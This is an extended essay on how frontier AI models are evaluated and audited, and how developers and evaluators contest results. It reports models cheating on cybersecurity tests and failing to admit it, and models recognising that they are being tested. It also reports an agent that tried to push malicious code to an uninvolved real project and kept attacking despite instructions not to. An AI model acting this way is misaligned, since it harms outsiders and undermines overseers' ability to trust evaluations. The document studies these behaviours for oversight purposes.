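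A model can also pass without having the ability under test. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has only exploited the environment. The institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions, probed the evaluation software or attacked systems unrelated to the task. When asked, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote down almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated.

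Whether a dishonest pass should count depends on who else could use the shortcut. If a model finds a published attack online, a criminal could do the same, so a test of real-world danger should probably count it. If the model reads the answer out of the scoring program, it has found a weakness in the test that no real target would share. An auditor should read transcripts to classify these passes and publish the score with and without them.

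Many evaluators now use a second model as the grader, so disputes over a test also cover how well that model grades. The International Network advises comparing a sample of machine grades with human ones, which helps check the grader. It would also be wise to try a grader from a different company, in case a model is lenient towards text that resembles its own.

### Whether a clean result counts when the model suspects a test

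In pre-release tests, UK AISI found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has a chance to do otherwise. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such findings as part of a wider decline in how well AI systems can be monitored. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), reports that some properties that oversight relies on are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

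Researchers disagree about how useful these tests still are. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations remain among the best evidence available. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, saw strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve any very long-term goal. UK AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and found them divided over whether staged temptations, known as honeypots, give meaningful evidence of misalignment.

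Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour, but in 960 of them the model says it might be in a test. The overall result rules out a failure rate above about 0.3%. The model voiced no suspicion in the other 40 runs, and 40 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Even this is optimistic, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The full result is still evidence against the idea that the model misbehaves whatever the conditions. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary use, and the auditor should state this limit in the conclusion.

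A model's suspicion that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its values, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated and believes nobody can get hurt. Evaluators therefore have to find out what kind of test the model suspects and how that suspicion affects its behavior.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic's reporting on Mythos 5.2 leaves this effect unclear. Anthropic found, using tools that read a model's internal state, that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema could find little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount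 a good score.

An auditor could check whether signs of a test change a model's behavior by running each scenario twice, once with the usual signs and once with as many as possible removed. Krywko described a similar comparison by Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model thought it was talking to. Comparing runs in which a model voiced suspicion with runs in which it did not would be less reliable, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also be the most tempting.

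The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam talked about being tested during safety evaluations with a baseline from real traffic. Excluding tests in which users try to defeat the model's safeguards, the two rates were similar. This suggests, as far as stated suspicion can show, that the scenarios did not seem especially artificial to Beam. An auditor who records both rates, and reports results separately for runs with and without stated suspicion, can at least show how much a clean result depends on runs in which the model voiced suspicion.

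After an earlier round of its sabotage tests, UK AISI noted that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. An auditor could run a test many times and still miss this behaviour if the test never gave the model a convincing opportunity.

### Measuring very long tasks

METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI ability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which METR published in November 2026, reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

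Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that in February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. At the rate METR reported in November, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 108 hours in a little over seven months, and evaluators would need tasks four times as long.

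Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because skilled people have to do them first. If three people each attempted 20 tasks that took 27 hours each, they would work 1,620 hours in total. At $150 an hour, a rate METR assumed in another study, this would cost $243,000. Evaluators may be tempted to use fewer people or fewer tasks, which would make the result less certain.

Critics have challenged the measure itself. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR had already acknowledged that most of its tasks allow automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. This claim has some support from OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its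 agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

These findings can all be true, because OpenAI's staff hand over messier work than METR can put in a test. The better measure for an audit depends on the danger being assessed. Breaking into a server has a clear goal and sign of success, so it resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does. Running a long criminal operation, with people to persuade and setbacks to adapt to, looks more like the work Naam has in mind.

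The choice of success rate can matter more than the choice of tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A developer could quote 27 minutes and an auditor almost five hours from the same data. The audit report should therefore give the success rate for each range of task lengths, the number of tasks in each range and the full confidence interval. If the model solved nearly all the tasks, including the longest, the auditor should give only a lower bound on the time horizon.

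METR has also tried a measure that has no fixed ceiling and so can keep rising as models improve. The expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The measure depends on a rough estimate of what the human work cost.

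### One incident, two explanations

In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the institute had run the evaluation 122 times on seven models, and that agents acted against real targets in 10 of those runs.

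The incident can look more or less alarming depending on what one counts. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts runs instead and finds such actions in nine of the model's 43 runs. Some challenges also had faulty instructions that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with these instructions. A developer could argue that the faulty set-up provoked the behaviour, while a critic could answer that a trustworthy model would have stopped.

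The institute replayed the incident in a simulation where the model could not reach the internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when questioned separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even after 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

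An auditor who only asked Mythos 5 whether the attack would be acceptable would often have received a reassuring answer. Five other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did, so interviewing a model is a poor substitute for watching it work.

The researchers then built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight models. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

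| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
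| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might do worse in a scenario where attacking was easier. Opus 5.5's result is more encouraging, although even with no deliveries in 100 scenarios, the true rate in scenarios of this kind could still be about 3%.

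Anthropic and the institute published their analyses on the same day in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models they compared and that newer Claude models behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the difference, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer Claude models.

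The two positions are closer than they sound, because "may have contributed" is compatible with "cannot rule out". If Anthropic's explanation is correct, it would justify more confidence in the newer models outside a test, but the institute's data don't establish that it is. The institute also lacked information about Anthropic's training that would help explain why the models changed.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may instead overstate what it would do to real people, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated, often for reasons that did not support that conclusion, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does little to protect real people.

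Critics can question the follow-up tests too. Every scenario began with a summary of failed attempts, which may have pushed the models towards extreme measures. The researchers reply that long tasks routinely involve such summaries. They also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations for all eight models. There is no evidence that this favoured Anthropic's models, but repeating part of the study with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

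The institute has since made its tests safer but somewhat less realistic. It had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened control of internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. An auditor can likewise cite the danger to outsiders to justify a less realistic test, but should say which abilities the restrictions might hide.

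### Testing a model and auditing a company

Even a perfect test of Mythos 5 would not show whether Anthropic could catch the same behaviour in its operations. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in an earlier incident, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

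The two statements concern different incidents, and perhaps different monitors, so both may be right. An auditor inside the company could check by running the July transcripts through the monitors as Anthropic had configured them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar checks, including testing how reliably monitors detect deception by reading a model's reasoning, and reviewing a sample of the cases they flag.

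A company can also search its records to answer questions about the past. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during hacking tests and reported three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

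The wider search is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20, and the staff already knew what those four looked like. An auditor could plant several dozen realistic fake incidents among the transcripts, without telling the people who run the search, and count how many of them the search finds.

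METR's largest recent company-level assessment shows that better access doesn't remove disagreement. In August 2026, Anthropic said its models had not yet sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, a threshold in its safety policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR spent 11 weeks interviewing staff and examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR could not have produced this estimate by testing public models.

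Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two depends on how one treats the uncertainty. The best estimate is just below the threshold, but a cautious reader could assume the company has crossed it because the data don't rule that out. METR also attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On simple arithmetic, AI alone would account for a rate of about 1.7, which is further below the threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

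Interviews alone would have given a very different picture, because staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. People may overestimate their own gains, or save time on work that was not slowing the research. METR had access to test scores, so it could compare these reports with measured progress. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

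### Fixing the test plan in advance

If both sides agree on a written plan before anyone sees the results, neither can choose the method that suits it afterwards. The plan should state the claim under test, the attacker, the number of attempts and scenarios, how to treat refusals and cheating, and what result would change the conclusion. Suppose a harmless model has a 5% chance of looking dangerous under any one analysis. An auditor who tries five independent analyses and reports the worst has a 23% chance of raising a false alarm. Similarly, a developer who tries several analyses and reports the most favourable is more likely to make a dangerous model look safe.

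The decision rule is the part of a test that developers most often leave vague. In a test of help with biological work, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next biological threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what estimate would have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had named 20 days beforehand, critics could have disputed the number but could not have suspected the company of changing it to fit the result.

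Plans can become too rigid, since an auditor may discover a serious danger that nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their methods as issues emerge. Auditors can keep that freedom by dating and explaining each change and reporting the original analysis next to the new one. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar when they left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it so often suspected a simulation, and disclosed the exclusion wherever it affected their results. A plan could also have set the level of suspicion that would exclude a model.

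### Running an experiment together

When two sides explain the same result differently, they can design an experiment for which their explanations predict different outcomes, and write down those predictions before running it. For the July incident, Anthropic and the UK institute could run Mythos 5 in the same scenarios with and without a statement that the task is an alignment test. If the attack rate stayed near 60% with the statement, awareness of a test would be a less likely explanation for the newer models' improvement. If it fell to 30%, awareness could explain much of the improvement. With 100 independent runs in each group, a fall that large would be more than four times the standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

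The experiment would not be decisive, because a model may respond differently to being told about a test than to working it out for itself. It would still give the two organisations a number to discuss. They have already done some of the groundwork. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, a larger group could see redacted versions, and the teams shared findings while writing separate reports.

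Joint research could also help settle the dispute over whether to allow one attempt or ten. A developer could examine the accounts it has banned for hacking and count how many times their users retried the same task. Ten attempts would look excessive for ordinary criminals if most users gave up after two or three tries, but would be too few if many used scripts that tried hundreds of times. The sample would exclude criminals the developer never caught, so the auditor should use the count to guide the test plan but not to limit it.

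### Replication and published dissent

A second team can reanalyse the original records or run the test again, and the two approaches catch different mistakes. The UK institute is sharing its transcripts from the July incident with METR for independent review. METR may find that the institute misread what happened, but the transcripts cannot show whether Mythos 5 would behave the same way in a new set-up. New runs can show that, and they can also reveal results that were due to chance. In METR's study of training speed, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress until careful verification showed that their gains were random noise.

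Replication is hard to interpret when each team uses its own method. OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the UK and US institutes do not use standardised tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. If the institutes reach different results, a developer can blame the method, and nobody can easily show otherwise. The institutes could first run a shared procedure to check that their laboratories agree, then each add its own tests. Agreement between different methods would then be stronger evidence than agreement between identical ones, because a flaw in a shared method may affect both results.

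Some disagreements will remain, and the audit report should show them. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them unduly influence the conclusions. An auditor could list factual errors separately from disagreements about method. If the developer says the auditor tested an outdated version of the model, the auditor checks and corrects the report. If the developer thinks that ten attempts are unrealistic, the auditor includes the objection, a reply and the results for both one attempt and ten. A regulator who later decides that one attempt was the right standard can then use the same audit instead of ordering another.

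## Agreeing the terms of an audit before it starts

A written test plan helps an auditor only if the auditor can hold the developer to it. Few laws yet require frontier audits, so auditors usually get that power from a contract. For example, if an auditor wants to give a model ten attempts at each software flaw, the contract determines whether the auditor gets the right version of the model, enough computing time, and permission to publish the result.

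On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more access to their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

### Scope and criteria

The parties first have to agree what the auditor will examine. Cotra says AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, so the parties may have to write such claims into the contract. Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted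 it inside OpenAI, and their reasoning would reveal it.

One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. The second is harder to disprove, because OpenAI could reply that a "strong" test should have been done differently. The contract can prevent that argument by specifying the tools and the number of attempts.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest to use reinforcement learning (training by reward). METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. It had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope is narrower. METR can therefore decide how many attempts an experiment uses, but it cannot switch to another training run if it suspects a problem there.

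Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will require audits that check this kind of compliance from 2028, so the agreements for these assessments are a poor template for those audits.

### Access and time

Six METR employees have offices and hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when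 the stakes justify it, though it would apparently decide for itself when they do.

OpenAI gives each assessor what it considers necessary for the agreed task, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training). It may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise is hard to enforce because a document can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing. A contract could require the company to give a written reason for each refusal and let the auditor publish a list of the refusals.

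The time available also varies widely. Apollo's team of six has four months, or about 100 person-weeks if everyone works full time. Transluce has six weeks, with plans for about eight more in early 2027. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, for a separate assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. A developer can reduce the working time in any of these audits by answering requests slowly, so the contract should extend the deadline by the time the auditor spends waiting.

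### Payment

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment but accepted free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR has also received tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Working without a fee avoids the conflict of interest that payment creates, but the developer still controls a resource that the auditor needs. Ten attempts use about ten times as many tokens as one, so a developer could block a method that requires repeated attempts by supplying no more tokens after the first. The parties should agree the token budget along with the test plan.

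Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. A careful contract would also cover job offers and takeover talks. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

### Staff contacts

Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. OpenAI's terms for Apollo are much tighter, allowing it to speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

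Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo verifies it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that staff ran a safety test 20 times and reported only the best result. Apollo could publish this only if it found the other 19 results in the records or OpenAI confirmed them. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions.

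This rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information. But a request for confirmation could reveal who spoke to Apollo, especially if OpenAI has approved only a few people. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would protect sources better.

### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI employees have a recent reason to be careful. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation.

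Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

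An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different account, saying the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a later statement (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*), OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

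OpenAI did not describe the breach in that statement, so outsiders have little basis for deciding which account is right. The fear Wang described could arise either way, because an employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure of avoiding the same mistake. An audit contract could reduce that fear by listing what staff may tell the auditor and stating that sharing it does not break company policy. The company should give its employees the same list.

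### Security

Developers worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to competitors. METR's team at Anthropic therefore works separately even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels and uses codenames for unreleased models at the most restricted level.

OpenAI was stricter in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Both had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Despite these restrictions, they found several new vulnerabilities. But if only one person at an organisation may see the evidence, no colleague can check that person's interpretation of it.

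For some tests, neither side has to reveal its secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini in a secure computing environment at Google. The hardware verified which program it was running, so both parties could approve the code before AVERI's encrypted prompts and Google's model weights were loaded. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. An auditor could run a ten-attempt hacking test this way without showing the developer the software flaws, but the set-up would not help with interviews or internal records. Secure testing also does not guarantee that the public learns anything. AVERI reported its results to Google in confidence and published no safety score.

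### Draft review, redaction and publication

A developer needs to see a draft to correct errors and identify secrets, but it can also press for a more favorable conclusion. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a useful precedent. Anthropic planned to revise the report after METR found the report's evidence inadequate. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences so that readers could see how its opinion had changed.

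Redaction rights have differed even between audits by the same evaluator. In the OpenAI pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers of the summary can't tell whether it is complete or heavily edited.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's research assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

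Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is a serious safety argument, but it would justify hiding almost anything important about the speed of AI research. When a company withholds evidence for this reason, someone outside the company should be able to check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

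McCandlish described this assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators. The evaluators' terms are narrower. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may criticise the redactions publicly without revealing the redacted content. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full text and assessed both the scope of the redactions and the company's reasons for them.

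OpenAI can redact confidential information from its assessors' reports and ask the assessors to delay publication. A contract should set a maximum delay, because a finding about a model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model.

### When the parties disagree

Most of these arrangements let the evaluator reach its own conclusion, but they are much less clear about who resolves disputes over what evidence it may publish. The table compares their publicly described terms.

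| Arrangement | Disagreement about a finding | Disagreement about a redaction | What the public terms leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR's embedded team | METR publishes its view, and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can insist within the agreed categories, and METR can object publicly | Who decides whether a passage fits a category |
| Anthropic and first-tier evaluators, such as SecureBio | The evaluator needs approval to publish | Anthropic can withhold approval | What the evaluator may disclose if Anthropic refuses |
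| OpenAI and Apollo | Apollo publishes its own conclusions | Apollo can explain how the redaction affects them | Who decides whether OpenAI wants to protect a secret or avoid embarrassment |
| OpenAI and METR | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Who decides the scope of the planned second assessment if they cannot agree |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce publishes independently, except for results on internal-only models | OpenAI can redact confidential information | What Transluce may do about a serious danger in an internal-only model |
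| OpenAI and Goodfire | Goodfire publishes what it learns, although it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Whether Goodfire must publish a finding those researchers reject |

Anthropic is also developing a second tier, in which evaluators can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. Public criticism puts some pressure on a company, but METR will find it hard to persuade readers that a redaction is unjustified when they cannot see the redacted passage.

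### Private ways to settle a dispute

A right of reply is the option that takes the least effort. The auditor prints the developer's objection in the report and answers it. Frontier developers already use an informal version, as McCandlish did when he responded to METR on social media on the day it published. Readers learn what the disagreement is about, but have to resolve it themselves.

A second opinion from another evaluator can go further, and evaluators have begun to use this too. UK AISI, for example, is sharing its transcripts of Mythos 5's July attack with METR. The original contract has to allow this sharing, because an auditor bound to secrecy cannot pass the evidence on.

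Accredited certifiers must have formal procedures for complaints and appeals. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for firms that certify management systems, the people who handle an appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the certification decision, although the certifier remains responsible for the decision on the appeal. These rules apply to certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, such as the one Anthropic obtained in January 2025. They would not help much in the dispute over attempts, because under 42001 the company chooses the tests.

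In expert determination, the parties ask a specialist to answer a defined technical question and agree in advance to accept the answer. Commodity traders and companies that buy other businesses often use it, and it can take weeks, while a lawsuit takes years. Courts rarely intervene merely because the expert made a mistake, but the expert must follow the parties' instructions. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), a contract for gas oil specified one method of measuring density, and the inspector used a more modern and more accurate one. England's Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties. If an AI audit contract specified 10 attempts at a test and the expert ran 20, the losing party could argue that the result was not binding for the same reason.

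Arbitration is closer to a private trial. Arbitrators hear evidence and legal argument, then make an award that courts in more than 170 countries will enforce under the New York Convention of 1958, with narrow exceptions. It suits a claim that a developer broke the contract by cutting off access. It is probably too slow and expensive for a dispute about sample size, unless the arbitrators are specialists.

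The public descriptions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements mention neither expert determination nor arbitration. Both are still proposals for frontier audits, taken from other industries, although an unpublished contract could contain a standard arbitration clause.

### A model clause for disputes over method

Expert determination looks like the best fit for disputes over method, provided that the expert cannot suppress the auditor's conclusion. A clause could read:

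1. If the company objects to a method in the draft report, it has ten working days to identify the problem, propose an alternative and explain how the result would change.
2. The auditor replies within five working days and, if the data allow, calculates the result under both methods.
3. If they still disagree, an expert whom both sides chose before the audit has 15 working days to decide whether the auditor's method was a reasonable way to answer the question in the test plan. The expert may read everything the auditor read.
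4. The expert also decides whether any disputed redaction fits the agreed categories, and reports whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion.
5. The auditor publishes its conclusion, both results, the expert's decision and the company's reply within 30 working days of sending the draft. If the expert rejected the method, the auditor withdraws the finding or marks it as rejected.
6. The company pays the expert regardless of the decision and may not end the audit because of the dispute. The auditor may warn public authorities of an imminent danger at any time.

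The expert asks whether the auditor's method was reasonable, because more than one method may be reasonable. A stricter test would let the expert replace the auditor's choice with a personal preference. The clause also names someone to decide what is reasonable, which the evaluators' open letter did not do.

The dispute between Anthropic and METR over Anthropic's early warning threshold of two years' progress in one year shows how the clause could work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic had denied.

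METR's main estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 times, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Suppose Anthropic objected to the first figure and proposed the second. METR could reply, as it did in its assessment, that the second figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The expert would probably find METR's method reasonable, and the report would give both figures.

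The expert could decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold only if the test plan specified whether to judge by the best estimate or the whole confidence interval. The parties could have agreed on this in one sentence before the audit.

The clause would help most with the redacted evidence behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Under the fourth step, the expert would read that evidence and publish a second judgment on whether it supports the estimate, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

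## Contesting an evaluation before the European Commission

The European Commission can test a general-purpose AI model, or appoint experts to test it, without the provider's agreement. It can use the result to justify a fine or the model's withdrawal from the EU market. The provider may question the experts' independence and competence, but it has no formal right to challenge the test itself until the Commission proposes to act on the result.

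| Step | What the Commission may do | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask for documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | Explain and defend its own testing |
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 to 93) | Hold talks before a request or measure, if it wishes | Argue for a different test |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to the model and test it | Object to the experts, or challenge the access decision in court |
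| Measures or commitments (Article 93) | Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall, or make the provider's offers binding | Respond, offer commitments or go to court |
| Preliminary findings (Article 101) | Set out the suspected infringement | Read the file and reply in writing |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce it |

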